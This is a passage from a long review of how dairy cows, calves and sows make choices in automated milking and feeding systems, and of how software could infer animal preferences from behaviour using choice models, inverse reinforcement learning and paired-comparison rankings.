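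Demand tests would probably miss much of this value. Franks argues that an animal in such a test already has something to learn, decide and control, so the test can't measure how much it would gain by going from no choice to some. The tests are also based on the assumption that effort is only a burden, yet animals of many species will work for food when the same food is freely available beside them. Three of the ten cows in the brush experiment pushed the gate to get into an empty alley. They may have been exploring, or they may have found pushing a gate more interesting than standing in a pen. Franks suggests instead giving an animal an experience in a particular place and later seeing whether it spends more time there when the experience is no longer available.

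Englund and Cronin accept that most of this research used primates, and that nobody knows how many choices are best or what happens when people take choices away again. None of the experiments they describe on the benefits of control used cattle, pigs or chickens. More recently, Browning and Veit, and Littlewood and her co-authors, also used evidence from a narrow range of species.

Cows probably still benefit from control, since being able to affect one's surroundings is useful to almost any animal that moves around. But the size of the benefit is unknown. The dogs lost control over electric shocks, and a cow who has to wait two more hours for concentrate has lost much less. The evidence is strong enough to justify giving cows control where doing so has little downside, as with the brush, but not to show that the frustration of being overruled would outweigh a real risk of illness.

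### Which choices to trust

A cow's choice is most trustworthy when she has tried the options before and feels the results soon enough to learn from them. Going out to pasture on a dry evening meets both conditions if she has used the pasture for a season. If she also pushes a heavy gate to get there when there is feed indoors, a guardian has strong evidence that being outside is good for her at that hour. The same reasoning applies to where she lies, which floor she stands on and how long she uses a brush. She can feel a hard floor at once and move off it. Someone should still check her feet and general health now and then, because slow damage may not hurt until it is serious.

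Choices an animal makes when it first encounters something deserve much less trust. If a heifer who has never been outside turns back at the door, she has shown that the field is strange to her, and the sensible response is to leave the door open for a few weeks. An animal's choice between foods is also unreliable when the harm comes late, and so is its refusal of a vaccine. When an animal is ill or has very little to do, what it wants and what it ignores may reflect its condition, so a guardian should try to improve that before reading much into the choice.

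An animal's choice is sometimes good evidence of a need but poor evidence of how to meet it. The cows that pushed 90 kg for concentrate were almost certainly hungry, but more concentrate would have kept up the milk production that the farm was trying to reduce. Similarly, a calf that keeps returning to an empty feeder can judge its hunger very well but is a poor judge of digestion. Simply refusing it more milk for that reason would ignore the hunger. A controller could instead offer the milk in smaller portions, or pour an extra litre and watch for diarrhoea.

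## How far the system produces the choice

Researchers can't tell from a cow's visit to a milking robot whether she came for the concentrate feed, to relieve a full udder or to reach what lies beyond the robot. They have tried to find out by offering these separately, or by changing one feature of the barn and counting how often cows visit.

### Milking without the feed

Cows might want milking for its own sake. In a 1997 conference abstract, *Relative motivations of dairy cows to attend a voluntary automatic milking system*, Prescott, Mottram and Webster suggested that a full udder may be uncomfortable, or that a cow may transfer to the machine a wish to suckle her calf. If either motive were strong enough, a robot wouldn't need feed to attract cows.

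The same three researchers described four experiments on this question in *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze* (1998). A Y-maze is a passage that splits into two arms. In the first two experiments, six cows giving about 34 litres a day and six giving about 14 could choose whether to be milked. Each cow chose five times a day, three and a half hours apart. Over the last three days of each part, the high-yielding cows averaged 3.3 choices of milking a day and the low-yielding cows 2.1. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither figure is far from the 2.5 expected if cows picked an arm at random.

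In the third experiment, six high-yielding cows chose between milking and a third of a kilogram of concentrate feed, and they took the feed every time. The cows clearly preferred the feed when they could have only one of the two, but that doesn't show that they disliked milking.

The fourth experiment used a working robot open to 12 cows for 15 hours a day. With no feed inside, the high-yielding cows came for 1.2 milkings a day and the low-yielding cows for 0.8. The researchers then put concentrate in the robot, 4 kg a day for high-yielding cows and 2 kg for the others. Milkings rose to 4.0 a day in the high-yielding group and to 1.6 in the low-yielding group, but the second increase could easily have been due to chance.

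Individual cows varied widely around these averages. Without feed, one high-yielding cow averaged 4.1 milkings a day, while at least one cow in each group never went in. Prescott and colleagues conclude that individual cows may find milking pleasant or unpleasant, but that cows overall have only a weak desire to be milked. A dozen cows is a small sample, though the effect of feed on the high-yielding ones was too large to dismiss.

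A full udder probably still has some influence. Melin, Pettersson and colleagues (2006), in *Cow traffic in relation to social rank and motivation of cows*, watched 24 cows in a Swedish barn where a gate could turn a cow back from the feed and send her towards the milking robot. They followed each cow five times, for up to an hour after the gate had turned her back. Cows entered the robot sooner if more time had passed since they were last milked or since they last ate. In about a fifth of the observations, the cow used a cubicle instead, usually for most of the hour.

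### Moving the feed

If cows come to the robot mainly for feed, the feed's location should matter a great deal. Prescott's group tested this in *Effect of food type and location on the attendance* (1998), using a barn where cows had to pass through the robot to get from the bedded area to the feeding area. For eight days, 14 cows had forage in the feeding area and concentrate in the bedded area. The researchers swapped the two for the next eight days, then restored the original arrangement for eight more.

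Cows visited the robot 6.0 times a day when the forage was beyond it and 4.1 times when the concentrate was beyond it. The robot milked them about equally often, 2.6 and 2.4 times a day, because it milked a cow only if more than four hours had passed since her last milking. Putting the forage beyond the robot reduced the time cows spent eating it from 289 to 209 minutes a day. They also tended to spend less time lying down, 529 minutes a day instead of 620.

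The researchers also gave half the cows a kilogram of concentrate at each milking, which made no difference to how often they came. Feed in the robot had more than tripled the high-yielding cows' milkings in the earlier experiment, but the cows in this one already had to go through the robot to eat, so they had a reason to come with or without feed in the stall. A farm with this layout could truthfully say that its cows visit the robot without any reward inside it.

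Once the robot offers some feed, adding more may not bring cows in more often. In the Belgian pasture trial by Lessire and colleagues, cows allotted about 4 kg of concentrate a day came to be milked 2.22 times a day, and cows allotted about 2 kg came 2.17 times. The extra feed raised milk yield by nearly 3 kg a day, so a farmer might still think it worth buying.

### Closing the way round the robot

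Bach, Devant and colleagues (2009) provide the clearest comparison of barn layouts in *Forced traffic in automatic milking systems*. They kept 85 cows in two matching pens, each with one robot. The cows spent three months with free traffic and three months with forced traffic, in which they could reach the feed troughs only by going through the robot. They had the first month of each period to get used to the layout.

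| Per cow | Free traffic | Forced traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Milkings she came for by herself, per day | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| All milkings, per day | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Meals per day | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Length of a meal | 15.7 min | 20.4 min |
| Feed eaten per day (dry matter) | 20.4 kg | 21.1 kg |
| Milk per day | 30.9 kg | 29.8 kg |

Forced traffic made cows eat fewer, longer meals, though they ate about as much in total and gave about as much milk. The researchers counted a milking as voluntary if the cow came without being fetched. The voluntary share was about 77% under free traffic and 96% under forced traffic. A farm could therefore raise its rate of voluntary milking by closing the other route to the trough. A controller trained to maximise that rate might learn to do something similar.

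Commercial farms show a smaller difference in the same direction. Hoard's Dairyman (2023) describes a survey in which farms with guided traffic had to fetch 5% of their cows and farms with free traffic 8%. Guided farms also fed about 3 pounds (1.4 kg) less pelleted feed per cow per day, so free-traffic farms seem to rely more on feed to attract cows. Free traffic is still popular in the UK, where an adviser quoted in Farmers Guardian's *Free access vs guided robotic milking* estimates that about 80% of robotic systems are designed for it.

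Even small changes to the route can affect how often cows visit a robot. In *Behaviour of dairy cows under free or forced cow traffic*, Hendriks, Metz and colleagues (1998) ran three experiments with 20 cows each, using an imitation robot that gave 250 grams of concentrate once every six hours but did no milking. In one experiment, the cows could walk freely between the lying and feeding areas through either one passage or two. They visited the robot less when both passages were open. The robot gave the same feed in both cases, so the extra passage presumably made the robot easier to ignore.

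### Who waits

Other cows may block a cow's way to the robot. *Factors affecting cow behaviour in a barn* (Forsberg, 2008) compared free, forced and guided traffic in a Swedish herd of 45 to 50 cows. Free traffic gave the shortest queue. Low-ranking cows spent more time queuing than high-ranking ones and less time eating and resting, and these effects grew as the layout became more restrictive. But staff didn't have to fetch low-ranking cows more often, so a farmer who looked only at the list of fetch cows would have missed the problem. Melin and colleagues also found that low-ranking cows waited longer in their barn, spending an average of 20 minutes in the waiting area during an observation, compared with 13 for high-ranking cows.

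Cows still have to queue under free traffic. In *Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system*, Solano, Halbach and colleagues (2022) analysed two days of film of 40 of the 59 cows that shared one robot in a pen on a Wisconsin farm. The cows waited an average of 88 minutes a day, ranging from 5 minutes to more than five hours. Cows with their first calf waited about two hours a day in early lactation. Dominant cows could push past the end of a gate and go in ahead of those already waiting, and some cows leaving the robot displaced others in the line.

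Cows that waited at least two hours a day lay down for 9.5 hours, compared with 11.1 hours for the other cows. The waiting may have reduced their rest, although the study can't rule out that cows that rest less spend more time standing near the robot.

The film also recorded events that a robot's log would miss. Of 482 visits to the waiting area, 47% ended in a milking and 14% in a refusal. In the other 39%, the cow left without entering the robot, after 12 minutes on average. Some of these cows may have been standing there for another reason, but Solano and colleagues left out cows who were only passing through or going to a nearby cubicle. If most of the cows who left without entering had wanted to get in, more attempts failed outside the robot than inside it.

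The robot's position can also affect how long cows wait. In *Time budgets of dairy cows in a cow-calf contact system* (2023), cows that had contact with their calves waited 2.4 hours a day for milking, while cows without calves waited 1.2 hours. The researchers suggest that the robot's location relative to the calf area explains at least part of the difference, so the longer wait may not show reluctance to leave a calf.

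### Distance from pasture

A longer walk to the robot, much like a heavier gate in a demand test, makes a cow work harder for the same reward. According to Lessire and colleagues, cows milked by robots average 2.6 to 2.7 milkings a day in barns and around two when they graze. Forsberg cites Swedish research in which a pasture about 300 metres away seemed to reduce milkings, milk yield and grazing time, even though the cows had unlimited silage in the barn.

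A cow may stay out to remain with her companions, as well as to avoid a long walk. Cows keep together more on pasture than in a barn, so going to the robot may mean leaving the others. In another study that Forsberg describes, providing water in a distant field as well as in the barn didn't change how often the robot milked the cows, but it did let them graze for longer. Keeping water only in the barn to draw them back would therefore have reduced their grazing time without increasing the number of milkings.

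### Training, shocks and one-way gates

Cows also respond to what they learned on earlier visits. In two of the experiments by Hendriks and colleagues, the cows had free traffic first and forced traffic afterwards, and some never visited the imitation robot during the free phase. In the third experiment, forced traffic came first. Those cows kept visiting as often when the researchers later opened one free passage, but not when they opened the second. Hendriks and colleagues conclude that free traffic could work if farmers first condition cows to use the route. That is plausible, but each experiment used different cows, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

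Kramer and Bovenkerk describe more everyday training. Between September 2022 and April 2023, Kramer visited ten Dutch dairy farms, one of them nine times, and a cow sanctuary. Some farmers let young cows join the milking routine before they produced milk, as a kind of "internship". By contrast, the first-calf cows in Solano's herd had no training before they joined the older cows, which may be one reason they waited so long.

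Farms also teach cows with punishment. In many of the conventional parlours Kramer visited, a moving fence drove cows towards the entrance. It usually buzzed before it moved, and its wires could carry a current. Once cows had learned what the buzz meant, the sound alone got most of them moving. Most farmers usually left the current off but switched it on occasionally, some about once a month, so that the cows would not learn that the fence was harmless. A visitor on any other day would see cows walking calmly into the parlour without shocks.

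Kramer and Bovenkerk didn't measure how the number of visits to the milking robots depended on the feed inside or on the probe that can shock a lingering cow. A cow may leave promptly because she has finished what she came for or because she remembers the probe.

Cows also found ways around the machinery. Several went through one-way gates in the wrong direction, including one with obvious leg problems. Another did this to reach an area where a robot was giving forage to cows that had recently calved, and chased other cows away from the feed. Some cows banged concentrate dispensers to shake out a little extra. At one farm, cows stopped a feeding robot by butting it, and the farmer said the next model would carry an electric charge to prevent this. The charge would probably stop the butting without anyone learning why the cows did it.

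When a cow gets past a gate meant to stop her, she has found an option the designer tried to remove and made an effort to take it. This is good evidence that she wants what is on the other side, and better evidence of what she wants than if she had gone where the gate directed her. It doesn't show that she should have what she wants, particularly when she takes it from a cow that has just calved.

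### What a refused visit reveals

In a trial, Lessire and colleagues compared minimum milking intervals of four and six hours. Cows averaged 2.26 milkings and 0.93 refused visits a day with the four-hour setting, and 2.13 milkings and 1.23 refused visits with the six-hour setting. The longer interval added 0.30 refusals a day but removed only 0.13 milkings, presumably because many cows the robot turned away came back later. Milk yield did not differ significantly.

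Changing the interval can have a much larger effect. In an indoor experiment that Forsberg cites, cows averaged 3.2 milkings a day when the interval was four hours and 2.1 when it was eight. An eight-hour interval allows at most three milkings a day, so a cow that would like to come more often cannot show it.

Prescott's experiments and the timing of refusals in the Belgian trial both give reason to doubt that every cow the robot refused had come to be milked. The robot in that trial stood between two blocks of pasture, and its exit gates switched at seven in the morning and four in the afternoon to send cows to the other block. There were 80 refusals for every 100 milkings between four in the afternoon and midnight, but only about 21 between eight in the morning and noon. Many of the cows that came after four may have been trying to reach the other block. Cows probably made the same trip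 in the morning, but few had been milked during the night, so the robot milked most of them.

Concentrate can have the same effect as grass. Ketelaar-de Lauwere, Ipema and colleagues (1999), in *The influence of the accessibility of concentrate on the behaviour of cows*, studied 20 cows who always had free access to forage. For three weeks, the cows could reach the concentrate feeder only through the robot, and for the next three they could also walk straight to it. When the direct route opened, milkings fell from 3.0 to 2.6 a day, and visits without milking fell from 4.2 to 3.3. The drop in visits without milking narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that some cows had been walking through the robot to get to the feeder.

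A refused visit is still useful evidence. The cow walked to the robot, and often waited, so she probably wanted something in it or beyond it. But the number of refusals depends on the farm's rule as well as on the cow. A farm could eliminate refusals by setting the minimum interval between milkings to zero, without any change in what its cows wanted. Published averages can also leave out the most persistent visitors. Lessire and colleagues excluded 13 cows from their comparison, some because the robot refused them so often.

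### Calves and sows that come back for more

Calves that return to a milk feeder after using up their ration are easier to interpret, because the feeder offers only milk and something to suck. *Understanding Behavioural Development of Calves in Natural Settings to Inform Calf Management*, a review, cites a study in which calves on four litres a day went to the feeder 24 times a day, more than two and a half times as often as calves that could drink freely. A calf living with its mother suckles four to ten times a day. In *Performance and Behavioural Responses of Group Housed Dairy Calves*, calves being gradually weaned visited the feeder more often, and spent a larger share of their time in it without drinking, than calves still on their full allowance.

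Total visits are better evidence of hunger here than unrewarded visits. A calf with unlimited milk can get milk almost every time it comes, so comparing only unrewarded visits would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The restricted calves made more visits in total, which the feeder's rule doesn't guarantee.

The same signal can have other causes. *Effect of supplementation with n-3 polyunsaturated fatty acids and/or β-glucans* reports that calves given β-glucans, a type of fibre, made fewer unrewarded visits, and suggests the supplement left them less hungry. But earlier research linked a drop in such visits to illness. In *Associations between preweaning calf feeding behaviors with age at first calving*, calves that made more unrewarded visits performed better in their first lactation, perhaps because healthy, vigorous calves are more active. A farmer who saw visits fall would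 therefore need to check whether the calf was satisfied or sick.

Sows give a similar signal, and it weakens with experience. *Electronic sow feeding* (Ornelas, Garcia Manzanilla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 276 pregnancies on a farm where about 120 sows shared two feeding stations. Each sow got between 2 and 2.6 kg of feed a day and nearly always ate it in one visit. She then came back about two and a half times a day without getting any more. These extra visits fell by about 6% with each week of pregnancy and by about a fifth with each previous litter.

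Ornelas and colleagues think experienced sows have learned that a second visit isn't worth making. Sows may also move around less late in pregnancy. Neither explanation implies that they become less hungry. A controller that treated fewer visits as a sign of contentment couldn't distinguish a sow who had eaten enough from one who had given up.

Niblett, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Short-Term Increases in Feed Allowances on Growth and Sexual Development*, compared two rations in 42 young female pigs. Some got 2.72 kg of feed a day, while others ate as much as they liked, averaging 4.18 kg. In the 20 days before their second heat, the restricted pigs got feed on fewer visits a day (1.74 against 2.85) but came to the feeder more often in total, so they must have made more visits without getting any. The two groups grew at similar rates, so the smaller ration may have been enough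 for growth, but it left the pigs looking for more feed.

### Changing the menu, what animals learn and what they want

The system's settings shape an animal's choices in three ways. A one-way gate or a longer walk changes the animal's options. Training and shocks change what the animal learns to expect from each option. A smaller ration makes the animal hungrier, which changes what it wants.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the menu. Bach and colleagues tested the same cows in both layouts, so differences between individual cows can't explain why forced traffic produced more visits and fewer meals. Several other experiments, with different layouts and herds, had results in the same direction.

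Learning clearly affects choices too, though how much is less certain. Cows moved when they heard a buzz that had once come before a shock. The decline in the sows' visits and the effect of layout order in the imitation robot also suggest learning, but both have other possible explanations.

Whether these systems change what animals want depends on the kind of want. They certainly change temporary wants. In tests by Franchi and colleagues, a low-energy ration made cows push much harder for concentrate, while the number of daily milkings made no detectable difference to how hard they pushed.

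There is much less evidence that machines change an animal's lasting preferences. Kramer and Bovenkerk take seriously the idea that robotic milking shapes cows' desires to fit the system, but accept that this is hard to establish. Their most suggestive case involves calves that had grown up drinking from rubber teats. When these calves swam across a ditch to join the milking cows, they didn't try to suckle, but followed a farmer who was carrying a bucket of milk. They may have lost the wish to suckle from a cow, but a simpler explanation is that they had only learned that milk comes in buckets.

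To find out whether cows visit a milking robot out of necessity, habit or preference, a farm could change their route to the feed. Suppose the cows have had to pass through the robot to reach their feed for a year, and the farm then opens a free passage around it. If visits fall on the first day, the cows had been coming because they had no other way to the feed. If visits fall slowly over several weeks, habit probably kept the cows coming until they learned the new route. Cows who still go to the robot months later, with the same feed available elsewhere and nobody fetching them, probably want the milking or something else about the visit.

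A choice can still deserve weight even if a system produced it. If a gate lets a cow reach her feed only through the milking robot, her walking through it is poor evidence that she accepts milking. But if a feeder's settings make a calf hungry, the calf really is hungry, and the system should respond when it returns to the teat. If the calf wants more only because of how the feeder is set up, that is a reason to change the settings.

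### Making a choice more informative

The most useful change would be to separate feed from milking. A farm could offer the same concentrate in the robot and in an ordinary dispenser, equally far from where the cows lie, with a free route to both. A cow who then chose the robot would show some interest in being milked. Prescott's results suggest that many cows would come only about once a day or not at all, so people would have to check udders and fetch more cows. Most farms couldn't keep this up permanently. A trial of a few weeks, after the cows had learned both options, could still identify those who dislike the robot and have been tolerating it for the feed.

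It would also help to tell cows in advance whether the robot will accept them. A light or sound noticeable from the lying area might work, since cows on the Dutch farms learned what a buzz meant. Once cows had learned the signal, a cow who came without it would probably want something other than milking, such as the field beyond, and other cows would avoid a wasted walk.

Less competition at the entrance would make a cow's absence easier to interpret. Solano and colleagues recommend training young cows before they join the herd, housing first-calf cows separately, and adding a barrier to stop dominant cows from pushing in front of the one waiting to enter. They also favour an exit that leads away from the queue. A camera over the waiting area could record cows who give up waiting, and the log should store these attempts alongside refusals and fetched milkings.

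For calves and sows, the best test is to give them more food for a few days. If a calf's visits fall when its allowance rises from six litres to eight, hunger was probably driving them. If they don't, someone should look for another cause, such as a wish to suck or too little to do. Similarly, if an experienced sow rarely returns to the feeder but readily eats an extra kilogram when the station offers it, her earlier absence didn't mean she'd had enough.

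Kramer and Bovenkerk suggest going further by letting cows try out prototypes, so that the cows' responses influence what gets built. Some cows have already gone the wrong way through one-way gates, which indicates that they would like to be able to pass in both directions.

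## What a controller can infer from behaviour

A farm might run trials like these for a few weeks a year. The rest of the time, its software has only the records of which animal came, when, and what the machine did. To infer what an animal wants from those records, the software needs a theory of how wants produce behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have developed several, mostly with people in mind.

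### Revealed preference and the donkey

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that made no claims about what went on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she prefers the first. If she is consistent, she won't buy the second basket on a day when she could still afford the first. Economists call this approach revealed preference, and they can test it on receipts without asking the shopper anything. This makes it attractive for studying animals, who can't answer questions.

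Another economist, Amartya Sen, objected in 1973 that behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone prefers. One of his examples was the donkey in an old story that stands between two haystacks, can't decide which is better, and starves. If failing to choose counts as a choice, the donkey has revealed a preference for starving. If it had gone to the left haystack, an observer would have concluded that it thought the left one at least as good as the right, although it had reached no such view. Sen also discussed prisoners who stay silent out of loyalty when each would get a shorter sentence by confessing. An observer judging by their choices would have to say that they preferred the longer sentence.

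A cow may walk to a milking robot because her neighbours did, or stay where she is because she hasn't noticed that a gate is open. To infer her preferences from her movements, an observer has to assume something about what she knew and how she decides.

### A model of inconsistent choices

A cow who likes hay slightly more than silage will still eat silage some of the time. The usual way to handle this in machine learning is a model called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain before criticising it. The chooser usually takes the better option, but slips more often when the options are close in value:

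P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options

Here c is one of the options, P(c) is the probability of choosing it, and U(c) is the value the chooser can expect from it. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. β measures how consistently the chooser picks the better option. The choice is random when β is zero, and the chooser almost always takes the best option when β is large.

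With only two options, such as going to the robot or staying put, the formula is simpler. The odds are the number of times the cow goes divided by the number of times she stays. The natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value between going and staying.

Two hypothetical cows use a robot that always gives feed with milking. In this example, β is 1 and staying put is worth 0. Each cow visits the robot on 73 of 100 occasions, so the odds of a visit are 73 ÷ 27, or about 2.7, and their natural logarithm is about 1. Feed and milking together are therefore worth about 1 unit to each cow. For either cow, the feed could be worth 3 and the milking −2, or the feed 0 and the milking 1. Recording more visits wouldn't separate the two values, because every visit brings both feed and milking.

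Now suppose the farm puts no feed in the robot for another 100 occasions. Cow A still goes on 62 of them, but Cow B goes on only 27. The logarithm of 62 ÷ 38 is about 0.5, and the logarithm of 27 ÷ 73 is about −1. These are the values of milking alone for Cow A and Cow B, and subtracting them from the earlier totals gives the value of the feed for each cow.

| Invented figures | Cow A | Cow B |
|---|---|---|
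| Goes when the robot gives feed | 73% | 73% |
| Value of feed plus milking | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Goes when the robot gives no feed | 62% | 27% |
| Value of milking alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Value of feed | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The two cows had identical records until the feed changed. Cow A likes being milked, while Cow B puts up with it for the feed. Prescott's group made the same change with real cows and found similarly large differences between individuals.

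A hundred occasions of each kind is barely enough. The 95% range for the value Cow B puts on milking is about −1.4 to −0.6, so she clearly would rather not go. For Cow A, the range for the value of the feed is −0.1 to 1.1, so she may not care about it at all. The value for milking also includes everything else about the trip, so Cow B might enjoy the milking itself but hate the queue.

The numbers also don't show that Cow B wants feed more than Cow A does. The calculation gives only β times the value. If Cow B chooses more consistently, with a β of 2, the feed is worth 1 unit to her instead of 2. Software could conclude that feed matters more to Cow B than avoiding the milking does, but it couldn't compare the strength of her wants with another cow's.

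A harder problem is that a robot's log records only visits, but the formula also requires the number of occasions when the cow could have gone and didn't. The programmer has to decide what counts as an occasion. If a cow makes 8 visits in a day and the programmer counts 11 occasions, the visit has a value of about 1. If the programmer counts 22, she stayed put on 14 of them, and the value falls to about −0.6. Comparing days with and without feed is safer, because the programmer's decision affects both. We would still infer that Cow B wants the feed.

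To test how much cows value feed, farms might prefer to double it rather than remove it, so that cows keep coming. This works only if the second portion is worth as much to the cow as the first. In the Belgian pasture trial, doubling the concentrate hardly changed how often cows came for milking. A controller that assumed both portions were worth the same would have concluded that those cows barely cared about feed, when they may just have had enough of it.

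The formula also goes wrong when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a cow goes to the robot half the time, and the farm installs an identical robot beside it. The formula gives each of the three equally good options a third of the choices, so it predicts that she will go to a robot two-thirds of the time, although she has no new reason to go.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

Cows also do things that benefit them only later, such as leaving a full trough to wait at a gate. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time, where the reward is a number attached to each situation or action. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a record of behaviour to compute which rewards that behaviour would be good at collecting.

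Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring goals from behaviour in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to help model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a goal that they could pursue for themselves. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* explains that Ng and Russell assumed the behaviour they observed was already the best possible way to reach its goal. Even under that assumption, many goals fit the same behaviour. For example, if every situation is worth zero to a cow, all her options are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything she does.

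Some rewards also cancel out. Suppose a cow dreads the waiting area, losing five units of wellbeing when she enters, and feels equal relief when she leaves, gaining the five back. Each round trip leaves her total unchanged, so apart from a small correction for delay, she has no reason to act differently from a cow who minds neither. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that no amount of data on behaviour in a fixed environment removes this kind of ambiguity.

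Changing the environment can remove some of the ambiguity, as it did when the feed disappeared from the invented robot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that some ambiguity can remain in a single environment even with unlimited, perfect feedback, and checks this on 200 random layouts. For a farm, a month of records from two barn layouts may therefore be more informative than years of records from one.

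*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't establish what an agent wants if the agent can make mistakes. The paper divides the source of behaviour into a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns that want into actions and includes the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward can fit them if paired with a suitable planner. A cow who walks to the robot and eats concentrate may want concentrate and be good at getting it, may want nothing and simply walk that way, or may hate concentrate and be very bad at avoiding it.

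Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program can't rule out the last two explanations by choosing the simplest one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. The program for a cow who pursues what she hates differs from the program for a cow who pursues what she likes by little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally long. The program for a cow who wants nothing is even shorter, because it needs no account of her goals and biases. Watching her in more barns doesn't help either, since all three explanations predict the same actions everywhere. The observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and can't get these from watching her.

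It is implausible that cows hate everything they eat, because an animal that reliably sought out what was bad for it would leave few descendants, and its hormones and calls offer some independent evidence. Smaller mistakes are harder to tell apart from preferences. Suppose a cow comes back to the milking robot 40 minutes after milking, five times a day, and the robot turns her away each time. If the programmer assumes that she knows the rule, the software will infer that she gets something out of the walk, but if the programmer assumes that she can't judge how long she has to wait, it will infer that she wants the feed and keeps guessing wrong.

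Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reasonably suggest assuming by default that the chooser makes good use of limited memory, attention and time. This favours the second reading of the cow's visits. Someone should still test this assumption, for example by giving the cow a signal when the wait is over.

### Goals recovered from worms and mice

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) applied inverse reinforcement learning to roundworms in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They raised the worms at a constant temperature, with or without food, then tracked them for an hour on plates that were warmer at one end. The fed worms' movements implied that they valued the temperature they had grown up at, while the starved worms' movements implied that they wanted to get away from it. An estimate of what an animal wants may therefore hold only for the state the animal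 was in when it was observed.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) used recordings of mice in a maze with 127 positions, one of which had water. Two groups of ten mice had explored it in the dark for seven hours, and one group was short of water. At each position, a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay.

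Zhu and colleagues assume that a mouse has a few goals and switches abruptly between them. Their software first estimates which goal was active at each step. It then computes the rewards that best explain the steps under each goal, uses those rewards to improve its estimate of when the mouse switched, and repeats. The researchers kept back a fifth of the paths for testing, and on those their method predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method in which goals changed gradually.

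For the mice that were short of water, the software found one goal that led by the shortest route to the water and another that led back to the entrance. For the other mice, it found one goal that kept them wandering in the maze and another that led back to the entrance. From the animals' movements alone, the software succeeded in recovering a difference in thirst that the experimenters had created.

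The names of the goals are less certain. Zhu and colleagues call them "thirsty", "exploring" and "tired", but the only evidence for tiredness is that the mice went to the entrance and stayed there. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) analyses the same thirsty mice with three goals instead of two, and calls the goal of returning to the entrance "homing". It also mentions that a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to leave the water even if it was wide awake. A dairy controller could similarly mistake a cow's departure after a refused visit for a loss of interest.

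Newer methods predict behaviour better. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues let an animal's rewards depend on what it has already done as well as where it is. That would suit a cow who has just eaten or been turned away. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (2026), Jha, Shi and colleagues inferred a small set of goals that mice switched between while catching crickets, and tracked how the goals of other mice changed as they learned a maze. Both models predicted actions that the researchers had not used to fit them. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, good predictions can't confirm the goals, because the wrong goals combined with a suitable planner predict equally well.

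Evidence other than behaviour would help more. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the rewards inferred from the behaviour of mice moving freely around an arena with the mice's levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals about reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in dopamine. That result is encouraging for research, but the correlation is too weak to justify overruling an animal.

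None of the milking robots and feeders described above infers an animal's goals in this way. Their published rules compare a waiting time, a ration or a predicted yield with a limit. The survey *Leveraging imitation learning in agricultural robotics* presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way for farm robots to learn from human experts, so a robot would infer the expert's goals rather than the animal's. It is unclear whether any manufacturer has tried the method on livestock.

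### Ranking several options from pairs

An animal often has more than two things to choose from. One solution is to test the options in pairs and combine the results, although the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five options to 45 for ten. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, used this method with pictures for people and drinks for macaques and mice.

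They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a "worth" between 0 and 1, with the worths adding to 1. The probability that one option beats another is its worth divided by the sum of both options' worths. This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with the worth in place of exp(β × U).

For 11 mice, almond milk had a worth of 0.52, apple juice 0.30, water 0.15, a weak acid 0.02 and bitter quinine 0.01. The probability that a mouse prefers almond milk to apple juice is then 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.30), or about 63%. For almond milk over water, it is about 78%.

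Pfefferle and colleagues also propose two measures of how far to trust a ranking. The intransitivity ratio is the share of triples of options for which an animal's choices are circular, as when it prefers juice to water, water to acid, and acid to juice. The consensus error measures disagreement between animals and runs from 0% when they all agree to 100% when they split evenly. For the five drinks above, no mouse made circular choices and the consensus error was 16%.

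The mice also ranked five drinks that differed much less: two weak sugar solutions, water, and weak solutions of salt and acid. This time the intransitivity ratio was 32% and the consensus error 85%. Paired choices among three drinks can turn out in eight ways, two of them circular, so choosing at random would give a ratio of about 25%. The mice were no more consistent than that, and their ranking put the weaker sugar solution above the stronger one. A controller should ignore a result like this.

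The worths reveal less about the strength of a preference than they seem to. For each pair of drinks, the researchers recorded only which one a mouse visited more often, not how much more often. A drink that every mouse slightly preferred would therefore score higher than one that most mice strongly preferred and a few disliked. With people, the rankings closely matched published ratings of the same pictures, but the researchers used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the options and not the distances between them.

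A farm that adds a new feed may not have to test it against every other feed, but it has to pick informative pairs. Pfefferle and colleagues simulated this by removing one drink and putting it back with only some of its test results. When they kept only quinine's comparison with almond milk, the favourite, quinine returned to its correct place in 1 of 200 simulations, because losing to the favourite gives little information about where a drink ranks. When they kept its comparisons with water and acid instead, quinine returned to its correct place in 77 of 200.

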